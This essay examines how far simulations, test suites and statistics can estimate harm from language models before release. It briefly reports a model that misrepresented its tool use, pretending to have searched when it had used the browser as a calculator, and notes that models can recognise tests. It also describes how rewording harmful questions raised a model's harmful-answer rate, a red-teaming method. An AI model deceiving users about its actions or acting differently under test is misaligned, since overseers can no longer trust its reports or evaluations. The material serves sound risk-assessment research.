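# Limits of simulation for estimating harm from systems with unbounded input and output

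## What a simulation must supply to estimate harm

Before an AI system is released, developers and regulators often need to estimate how much harm it will do. There is little field data at that stage, meaning observations of the real system with real people or in its real setting, so simulation is a common substitute. Simulation here means any procedure that stands in for real use, such as a set of test questions, a batch of old conversations for a new model to answer, a program that plays the part of a user, or a numerical model of how an accident might unfold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit all recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess large-scale risks, but leave the methods largely undefined.

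Suppose a company is about to release a new chat model and wants to know how often it will harm someone in its first month of use. The answer depends on the model, who uses it, what they use it for, and what they do with its replies.

### An average over three things

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The most straightforward reading, according to Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, is expected risk: multiply the probability of each harmful event by its severity, and add up the results. For a system that takes inputs and returns outputs, it helps to split each event into its steps:

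expected harm per interaction = Σ P(x) × P(y | x) × h(x, y)

The sum runs over every input x and every output y. P(x) is the share of real use that input x makes up. The inputs a system receives in real use, together with their frequencies, form its operating distribution. P(y | x) is the probability that the system produces output y when it receives x. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same input can get different outputs. The term h(x, y) is the average severity of the real-world consequences when the person who sent x receives y, and it is zero for most pairs. Multiplying the sum by the number of interactions in a month gives the expected harm for that month.

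A simulation has to supply all three terms, and leaving one out implicitly sets its value. For example, giving equal weight to each of the 500 questions in a test suite treats them as equally common in real use, and only counting bad replies treats them as equally harmful.

The middle term is the easiest to supply, because the developer has the actual system and can run it as often as the budget allows. But one run per query is not enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, sampled single queries repeatedly and measured how often each produced a given unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. Many queries had a small but nonzero probability, below 1 in 100, including some attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refused on most tries. The other two terms are harder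 to supply, since P(x) requires knowledge of future users and h(x, y) requires knowing what they will do.

### Unbounded input and output

A system has unbounded input and output when its possible inputs and outputs are too many and too varied to list, or to divide in advance into classes known to behave alike. Unbounded does not mean infinite. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of English. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, do the same sum for very short texts. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of just 20 tokens, while one estimate puts the number of particles in the observable universe at 10⁸⁰. Nobody will test every input. (Whether some cleverer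 procedure could compute the harm in principle is a separate question, with its own proofs.)

A large number of possible states does not by itself make a simulation unreliable. A bridge simulation that tracks a million quantities to three digits each has 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far more than the chat model has pages, yet engineers rely on such simulations every day. A slightly heavier load usually bends the bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and infer what happens at the loads between them. That inference fails in some cases, such as when a column suddenly buckles, but theory gives engineers a good idea of where to look for them.

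In a digital system, small changes do not reliably have small effects. A 2007 post on the blog Wordyard, about an essay by the software engineer David Parnas on missile-defence software, contrasts digital systems with the volume knob of a radio. Anyone who knows how loud the radio is at two settings can work out the loudness in between, but a digital system has a great many discrete states, and knowing one reveals little about the next. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra goes further in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, defending his view that computing has no meaningful measure of distance under which small changes reliably have small effects. For example, 32 bits can encode any whole number from 0 to about 4.3 billion, and 32 single-bit changes lead from the lowest to the highest, so at least one of those changes must move the value by more than 130 million.

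A one-character change in a system's input or output can greatly change the harm it causes. If "Delete the files that are now backed up" becomes "Delete the files that are not backed up", an agent that follows the instruction destroys the only copies. One extra character in a reply can change a recommended drug dose from 5 milligrams to 50.

Programmers of ordinary software avoid testing every input by sorting inputs into classes. A tax programmer can read the code, see that every income within a bracket goes through the same lines, and test one income per bracket plus the boundaries. Nobody can yet identify such classes from a language model's billions of parameters. Language models usually treat two phrasings of a question alike, and averages over many inputs can be fairly stable. But nobody knows a rule for telling when a result for one text also holds for similar texts, so one test cannot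 in general stand for many. For the same reason, Reuel and colleagues hold that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm. If a behaviour does not appear, the model may be incapable of it, or the tests may have failed to elicit it.

### A reactor, a car and a language agent

Older safety engineering could usually start from a list of what might go wrong, even for complicated systems. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward at each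 safety system depending on whether it works. Analysts assign a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along each path. If core damage requires two independent pumps to fail, and each fails once in 100 demands, that path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand.

The estimate depends on a complete list of failures, because a failure that nobody put into the tree adds nothing to the total. Reactor analysts can overlook failures too, but they work with known parts that break in broadly known ways. Jackson and colleagues argue that people can clearly specify and bound the ways of failing in nuclear power and aerospace, but not in the most advanced AI systems.

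A self-driving car has open input, because its cameras can encounter any street scene, but its output is limited to steering, braking and acceleration. The harm that matters most is a collision, which a simulator can compute. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for a UK defence laboratory, compare four ways of testing such a car: a wholly virtual test, a virtual environment with the real hardware, a test track, and real roads. In the virtual test, engineers can stage a crash without risk and repeat it as often as they like, but the input may be unrealistic. The report mentions moving trees and pedestrians who walk impossibly fast, and a virtual road gives no feedback from bumps. Real roads supply real data, including events that nobody anticipated, but tests there are harder to control and repeat, and they put other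 people in some danger. Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient fidelity, untested edge cases and unrepresentative data among the reasons to doubt a trial or simulation.

A language agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. Both its input and its output are unbounded. It can produce any text or command, and each command may change what it reads next, so the tester cannot fix the inputs beforehand. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. They add that rebuilding the exact state of those files and services may be infeasible, but running an unreleased model on the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

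### Four kinds of simulation

Testers have four main ways to simulate real use. They can write or select test questions by hand, replay real inputs from the past through the new system, or have a program, usually another language model, play the user in a conversation with the system. They can also build a risk model, which is a chain or network of steps from a system's capability or output to harm in the world, with a probability or a size attached to each step. Each method gets the three terms of the formula from different sources.

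| Kind of simulation | Inputs | Outputs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | Chosen by testers, often for difficulty | The real system | Usually none; a grader labels the output |
| Replayed real inputs | Past use, usually of an earlier system | The real system | Usually none; at most, simulated tools |
| Simulated users | Generated as the conversation goes on | The real system | The simulated user's reaction |
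| Risk models | Assumed numbers of users, attackers or attempts | A capability score or a probability | Estimated step by step, from data or expert judgement |

No row has real entries all the way across. How much that matters depends on the coverage, representativeness and fidelity of the simulation.

Coverage is how much of the operating distribution, and of the ways a system can fail, the tested inputs include. Representativeness is whether inputs appear in the simulation as often as they do in real use. A test can have one without the other. A hundred carefully chosen questions about overdoses may cover the ways a model can fail on that subject without showing how often the subject comes up. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations gets the frequencies about right but may include no conversation about overdoses. Williams and colleagues argue that the usual pre-release tests fall short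 on both, because they are too narrow and use a deliberately distorted selection of possible inputs. They add that models can often recognise these as tests. Their own method replays a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. They argue that with representative inputs, coverage depends mostly on how many conversations one replays and how well one can spot misbehaviour in the results.

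Fidelity is how closely the simulated environment, including its tools, users and consequences, behaves like the real one. It can be poor even when the inputs are good. In the same study, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned its habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to differences between the test and live environments, and much less to any change in what users were asking.

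### From a bad reply to a month of use

That forecast, like most measurements of this type, was about replies rather than injuries. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and had another model label the final reply in each conversation. In their experiments on dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues checked for keywords, so a reply to a question about chlorine gas counted as useful if it contained the word "bleach". Whether anyone comes to harm depends on who reads the reply, what they already knew and what they do next. Reuel and colleagues observe that it may be unclear whether an output is harmful without knowing the context.

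An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on this step. Suppose the new chat model gives a dangerous reply once in a million interactions, and one dangerous reply in 50 leads to an injury. The chance of injury is then 1 in 50 million per interaction. If people have 100 million interactions with the model in its first month, the company should expect 100 dangerous replies and two injuries. If instead only one dangerous reply in 5,000 leads to an injury, the expected number of injuries falls to 0.02. The model's replies are the same in both cases, so the company could not tell the cases apart even by measuring the replies perfectly.

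The chance of at least one injury over the whole month is a different quantity. If each of n queries produces a behaviour with its own probability pᵢ, Jones and colleagues give the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which is one minus the product of the chances that each query does not produce it. For injuries at 1 in 50 million per interaction, over 100 million interactions, this comes to about 86%. In the second version of the example, it is about 2%.

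The formula assumes that harm in one interaction is independent of harm in any other, but real harms may cluster, for instance when a dangerous prompt spreads among users. If injuries came in groups of ten, the expected number would still be two a month, but the chance of any injury in a given month would drop to about 18%, and a month with any injuries would have at least ten.

Gasiola and colleagues show that the choice between these quantities has legal consequences. The probability that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, while the probability that at least one interaction causes harm over a year is much higher. A provider could call either "the probability of harm". They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower risk class, and recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several interpretations.

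They also object to relying on the average alone. Two injuries a month and one disaster every ten years that injures 240 people have the same expected harm, but few people would regulate them alike. In their view, severity implicitly comes first under the AI Act, and probability is considered only afterwards. If so, an accurate forecast of the average month can still miss the outcomes that matter most to the regulator.

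## Whether harm could be computed in principle

Nobody can test every input, but engineers can sometimes work out what a program will do by reading its code. A system's harm might be calculated in the same way, from its code and a good enough description of the world. The main arguments against this possibility come from the theory of computation, earth science, and a dispute about mathematical proofs of AI safety.

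### A harm-checker for every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that nobody can build a checker that always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input would harm humans.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. A programmer could then write a second program that gives its own code to Halt and does the opposite of what Halt predicts. The second program loops forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will loop forever, so Halt is wrong in either case.

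A perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem in four steps:

1. Choose any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world. If that run ever stops, HaltHarm goes on to do something that certainly harms people.
3. The isolated run cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
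4. Run the harm-checker on HaltHarm. Its answer also reveals whether T stops on I.

The harm-checker would have to determine whether any program T halts on any input I. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every case. For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop if it finds one, and HaltHarm could delete a hospital's patient records only if T stops. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

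Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They assume that such a system could run any program and that its input could include anything in the state of the world. A checker for that system would then have to work for all programs.

The best objection is that developers do not need to check all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers it unlikely that anyone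 could contain a powerful AI, notes that the proof applies only to the problem of checking arbitrary programs.

CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, because developers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs. This objection is weaker for language agents, many of which can write and run code. But the proof also requires that T be able to run for any length of time, and real systems have time limits. A checker can determine whether a program does harm within its first billion steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps.

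The chat model from the earlier example is an even easier case. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and its replies have a maximum length, so every run ends. A computer could in principle calculate P(y | x) in the formula for expected harm, the exact probability of any reply y to any input x, by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Nobody will ever do this for all possible inputs because it would take too much computation.

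Simulating even a tiny program can take a lot of computation. In an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) describe a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only two symbols and five working states. It runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

The theorem also concerns exact yes-or-no answers, while a company forecasting injuries only needs a good estimate. A forecast of two injuries a month is still useful if the true figure is 2.3. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods have made progress on other problems of this kind, and conclude that in the best case people would have to accept a small but positive error rate. In the 2016 version, they note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident for all practical purposes, but they doubt that this confidence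 would extend to a superintelligence.

So computability theory does not rule out a useful estimate for a particular system. The proof assumes an action that certainly harms people, but anyone making a real estimate has to work out which outputs do harm. The other two terms of the formula, P(x) and h(x, y), describe what people will ask and what will happen to them afterwards, which nobody can determine from the system's code.

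### Models of open systems

Earth scientists have long argued about how far to trust simulations of systems they can only partly observe. By the early 1990s, they were using groundwater models to predict how radioactive material would move through the rock at proposed waste sites. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can determine this.

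They define verifying a model as showing that it is true, which they say is possible only in a closed system, where the modeller has independently established that every component is correct. Mathematical proofs are closed because their symbols mean only what mathematicians define them to mean. Groundwater models are open because they need figures for how easily water passes through each part of the rock, which geologists can measure only in some places and usually on a much smaller scale than the model uses. The measurements also rely on assumptions built into the instruments.

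Even if the model's predictions match the observations, concluding that the model is true would be a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a writer who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the writer at home the next day does not show that it is raining. Similarly, a match does not show that a model is right, because different models can fit the same data, and two errors in a model can cancel each other out unnoticed.

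The same thing could happen to the company with the chat model. Suppose it counts two injuries over 100 million interactions in its first month. One risk model assumes one dangerous reply per million interactions and one injury per 50 dangerous replies. Another assumes one dangerous reply per ten million interactions and one injury per five dangerous replies. Both predict two injuries. But if a new feature adds ten dangerous replies a month, the first model predicts 0.2 extra injuries and the second predicts two. The company could rule out one of the models by counting the dangerous replies, but other models would fit both counts, and their predictions might still differ, for instance about which users get hurt.

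Modellers can also adjust uncertain figures until the model's output matches the data, which they call calibration. Some hydrologists calibrate on one part of their data, compare the model with the rest, and call the second step verification. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fits the remaining data poorly at first, so the modellers adjust the figures again. The remaining data then becomes part of the calibration and is no longer an independent test.

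Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with data can confirm a model but never verify it. The degree of confirmation grows with the number and diversity of successful predictions. They suggest describing a model's fit as "excellent", "good", "fair" or "poor", because words like "validated" discourage further scrutiny. The dispute over terms also reached ecology, where Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential and others impossible.

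One objection is that this standard rules out too much, since no bridge simulation could meet it. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, and write that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. Philosophers of simulation add that experiments rest on models too. For example, researchers who compare users of the chat model with similar people who do not use it have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have had the same number of injuries, and that next year's users will resemble this year's.

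I find this objection convincing, though limited. The impossibility of verification applies to both field data and simulation, so it is no reason to prefer field data.

The important difference is how much confirmation each has. OpenAI researchers replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast rates of misbehaviour, then compared those forecasts with the rates they observed after release. That comparison provides confirmation for misbehaviour but not for injuries.

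### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that developers should aim for proofs. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

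The proof needs a world model because harm is an outcome in the world. Without one, a verifier can only prove properties of the inputs and outputs, such as that a reply never contains a certain word. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model follows from the laws of physics.

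Critics object that such a proof is only as good as its world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the guarantee did not cover a faulty transistor or the physical process of landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough.

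Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. According to a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues, the system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 99% for ten steps but 74% for 300, and a language agent can easily make hundreds of tool calls in one run. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the world model with the real world, which brings back the question of confirmation.

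Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without specifying the temperature. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things each person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them happens. The post adds that a monitor could compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and switch to a simpler, safer system if they diverge.

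The two sides disagree about how far a cautious test can replace a detailed simulation. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require a physical simulation of a whole human body over years. In 2022 the leading simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The post answers that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and to reject the virus if one can. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

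However, the test is conservative only for harm that involves a virus entering cells by itself. Dickson mentions that someone could also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A model that overestimates every danger its makers considered can still miss others.

For a chat model, the most cautious world model would allow for users doing anything at all with a reply. Almost any reply could then lead to harm, so the verifier would have to reject nearly everything. To get a useful result, the modellers would have to rule out some behaviour as too unlikely, which would require evidence about real people. Even then, the proof would only give an upper limit on harm. A company with a guarantee of fewer than 10,000 injuries a month would not know whether to expect two or 2,000.

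Defenders of the approach largely accept this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm can depend on many facts. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but concedes that it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots.

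### Surprise and confoundment

A missing mechanism is harder to deal with than a wrong number, because nothing in the model points to it. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, explains why by comparing mathematical models in economics with laboratory experiments on people. Both can surprise economists, but economists choose everything that goes into a model, so they can in principle trace a surprising result back to those choices. An experiment can also confound them by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain. Morgan attributes this difference to what each is made of. A model consists of mathematics, while an experiment contains real people, who can behave in ways that nobody built in.

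Morgan's main example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave participants cards that made them buyers or sellers and set their price limits, with numbers from a standard model of supply and demand, then let them bargain freely. The average price was lower than the model predicted, and sales were higher. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards the predicted equilibrium. If the rules had forced everyone to trade as the theory prescribed, he would have got the expected price and learned nothing. She warns that experimenters can "over-tame" their subjects in this way, and that an experiment needs to leave them some freedom to act unexpectedly.

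Other philosophers of science argue that whether experiments have this advantage depends on the case, since some experiments resemble the world poorly and some simulations overturn what their makers believed. Tests of language models combine features of both experiments and simulations. A replay of old conversations uses the real model, which can do things that no tester planned. For example, OpenAI's replay showed GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator. But no real users reacted to the new replies, so the replay could not reveal anything unexpected about users.

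Suppose some people rely on the chat model so much that they put off seeing a doctor. This can harm them even if every reply is accurate. If the company's risk model counts only injuries from dangerous replies, it will miss that harm. More runs of the simulation will not reveal it, but following real users for a few months might.

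## What a sample of tests says about failures it did not contain

A company could test a new chat model in a million conversations, find nothing wrong, and still release a model that hurts people. How much a clean result rules out depends mainly on the number of tests and how the testers chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers pick n conversations at random from real use, and the model fails in each with probability p. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean result would be very surprising, so the testers can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

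(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If each test fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

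| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations | Chance that the tests would include a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

In the earlier example, the chat model gave a dangerous reply in an average of one in a million conversations. A test of a million random conversations would contain no dangerous replies 37% of the time.

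The table describes the best case. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the million conversations are 10,000 conversations with 100 near-identical copies of each, the company has little more than 10,000 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3 in 10,000. If the testers wrote the questions themselves, the bound applies only to the kind of question they write.

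The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the tested model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that for someone with no prior opinion, who considers every failure rate equally plausible, the chance of another s conversations without a failure after n clean ones is n/(n + s). A million clean conversations therefore give even odds that the next million will also be clean, and about a 1% chance that the next 100 million will be.

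### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a flight computer meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish reliability at this level.

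Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid so much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they found that these models need too much testing as well. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the failures might not be independent, because both teams might misread the same ambiguous requirement. To confirm independence, engineers would have to look for joint failures, which are so rare that the testing would take as long as before.

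A company that adds a filter to its chat model faces the same difficulty in estimating how often dangerous replies will reach users. If the model gives a dangerous reply once in a million interactions, and the filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000, multiplying these rates gives one in a billion interactions. The real rate may be higher, because the developers may have trained the model to avoid the obvious kinds of dangerous reply, and the filter may be worse at catching the kinds that remain.

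Engineers have partly solved this problem by making the second program so simple that it may contain no faults. They can then use proofs and inspection to estimate the probability that it contains a fault, without waiting for it to fail. If the main program fails once in 100,000 uses, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, both fail together at most once in 100 million uses, as long as the two are independent. This could work for a limit on how many files an agent may delete, but not for a filter against bad medical advice, because nobody can write a short program that recognises bad advice.

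The infeasibility result is about extreme targets. It takes only 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientists can justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that safety standards would therefore be unlikely to require such numbers, and that engineers who merely follow a standard might miss chances to reduce risk.

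*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. People in the United States died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

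Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles. A developer can therefore learn about frequent harms much sooner than rare ones. Chat models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a company can run thousands of conversations at once. But the tests also have to cover far more use, and a failure rate that would be excellent for most software can still mean thousands of failures a month.

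### Inputs of a new kind

The rule of three treats all conversations alike. Testers might also want to know how much of real use their sample missed altogether. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed an estimate for this while breaking codes in the Second World War. It says that the share of future inputs that will be of a kind absent from the sample is about

(number of kinds that appear exactly once) / (number of inputs in the sample)

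If we remove one conversation from the sample, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind appeared exactly once. The share of conversations for which this is true shows how often a conversation is new compared with all the others, and the next conversation to arrive should be new about as often.

Suppose the company collects 100,000 conversations and sorts them into kinds, and 2,000 of the kinds appear only once. The estimate is then that 2% of new interactions will be of kinds the testers never saw, or about 2 million of the 100 million interactions in the first month. The estimate doesn't give a failure rate for those 2 million, so a model that handled every familiar kind perfectly could still fail in up to 2% of interactions.

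The method works well for things like species of butterfly, where biologists mostly agree on what counts as the same species. For text, someone first has to decide what counts as the same kind of conversation. If two conversations must match letter for letter, nearly every conversation is unique, and the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is close to 100%. This is correct but of no use to the company. If the testers instead sort conversations into 40 broad topics such as health and cooking, every topic appears many times, and the estimate is 0%. A question about a rare drug interaction then counts as familiar because the sample includes other health questions, such as ones about headaches.

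Sorting inputs by meaning does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way on all inputs of one kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, mostly without changing the meaning. For a question that asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the paper estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, would give a harmful answer to the original wording about once in 8 million tries. The estimate was 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method" to encourage xenophobic "stances".

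That is the most extreme of 25 results, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. But users phrase the same question in many ways, and testers who tried only the original wording would have recorded this question as safe.

### Extrapolating from small probabilities

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses two dangerous requests in testing passes both, even though it might answer the first once in 50 tries and the second once in a billion. Jones and colleagues use such differences in probability to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. They start from the elicitation probability of each query, introduced earlier, and look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

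Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, usually between 100 and 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the fraction S of the sample with a score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
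5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

The score stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so extending the line never gives a probability above 100%. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many random values tends towards one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that chance is a straight line. They chose this pattern by analogy with how language models improve during training, and rely on experiments to check it.

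To get the forecast for n queries, set S to 1/n and call the matching score Q:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, this rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q)). The paper's own formula for Q has a minus sign before b, apparently a slip, since it does not follow from the line above it.

This invented example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the largest elicitation probability is 1.1% in a sample of 100 queries and 6.6% in a sample of 1,000.

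| Number of queries | Largest probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% (measured) | 4.51 | −1.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.6% (measured) | 2.72 | −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 19% (forecast) | 1.64 | −0.49 |
| 100,000 | 37% (forecast) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.51 to the score. The company should therefore expect one query in 100,000 to succeed more than a third of the time, although none of its test queries succeeded more than 7% of the time. In this example, a is about −4.55 and b is about −11.5. With the wrong sign for b, the forecast success rate would be 99%.

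Small changes in the measurements can change the forecast a lot. If the largest probability among the 1,000 queries had been 5%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 27%, and if it had been 9%, 50%. Fitting ten points makes the line less sensitive than in this example, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

### How accurate the forecasts were

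For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of these queries and checked them against up to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's token probabilities.

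For the most dangerous single query, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Because most of these probabilities were tiny, the average error was still less than two percentage points. Jones and colleagues compared this method, which fits a straight line to the top ten scores, with fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. They were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line, and in a safety test a forecast that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high.

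The method did better at forecasting how many queries would cross a given threshold when none in the sample had. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about six, while those from the bell curve were wrong by a factor of several thousand. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. When the largest probability was below 50% in the sample but above 50% among the later queries, the forecasts predicted the rise 75% of the time.

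These results deserve some credit because the forecasts were about queries that the method had not seen, up to several hundred times as many as in the sample. But those queries came from the same generator as the sample. Jones and colleagues assume no distribution shift, meaning no difference between the inputs in the test and those the system receives later. They hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, and suggest drawing the sample from previous use or a small trial release. They also point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

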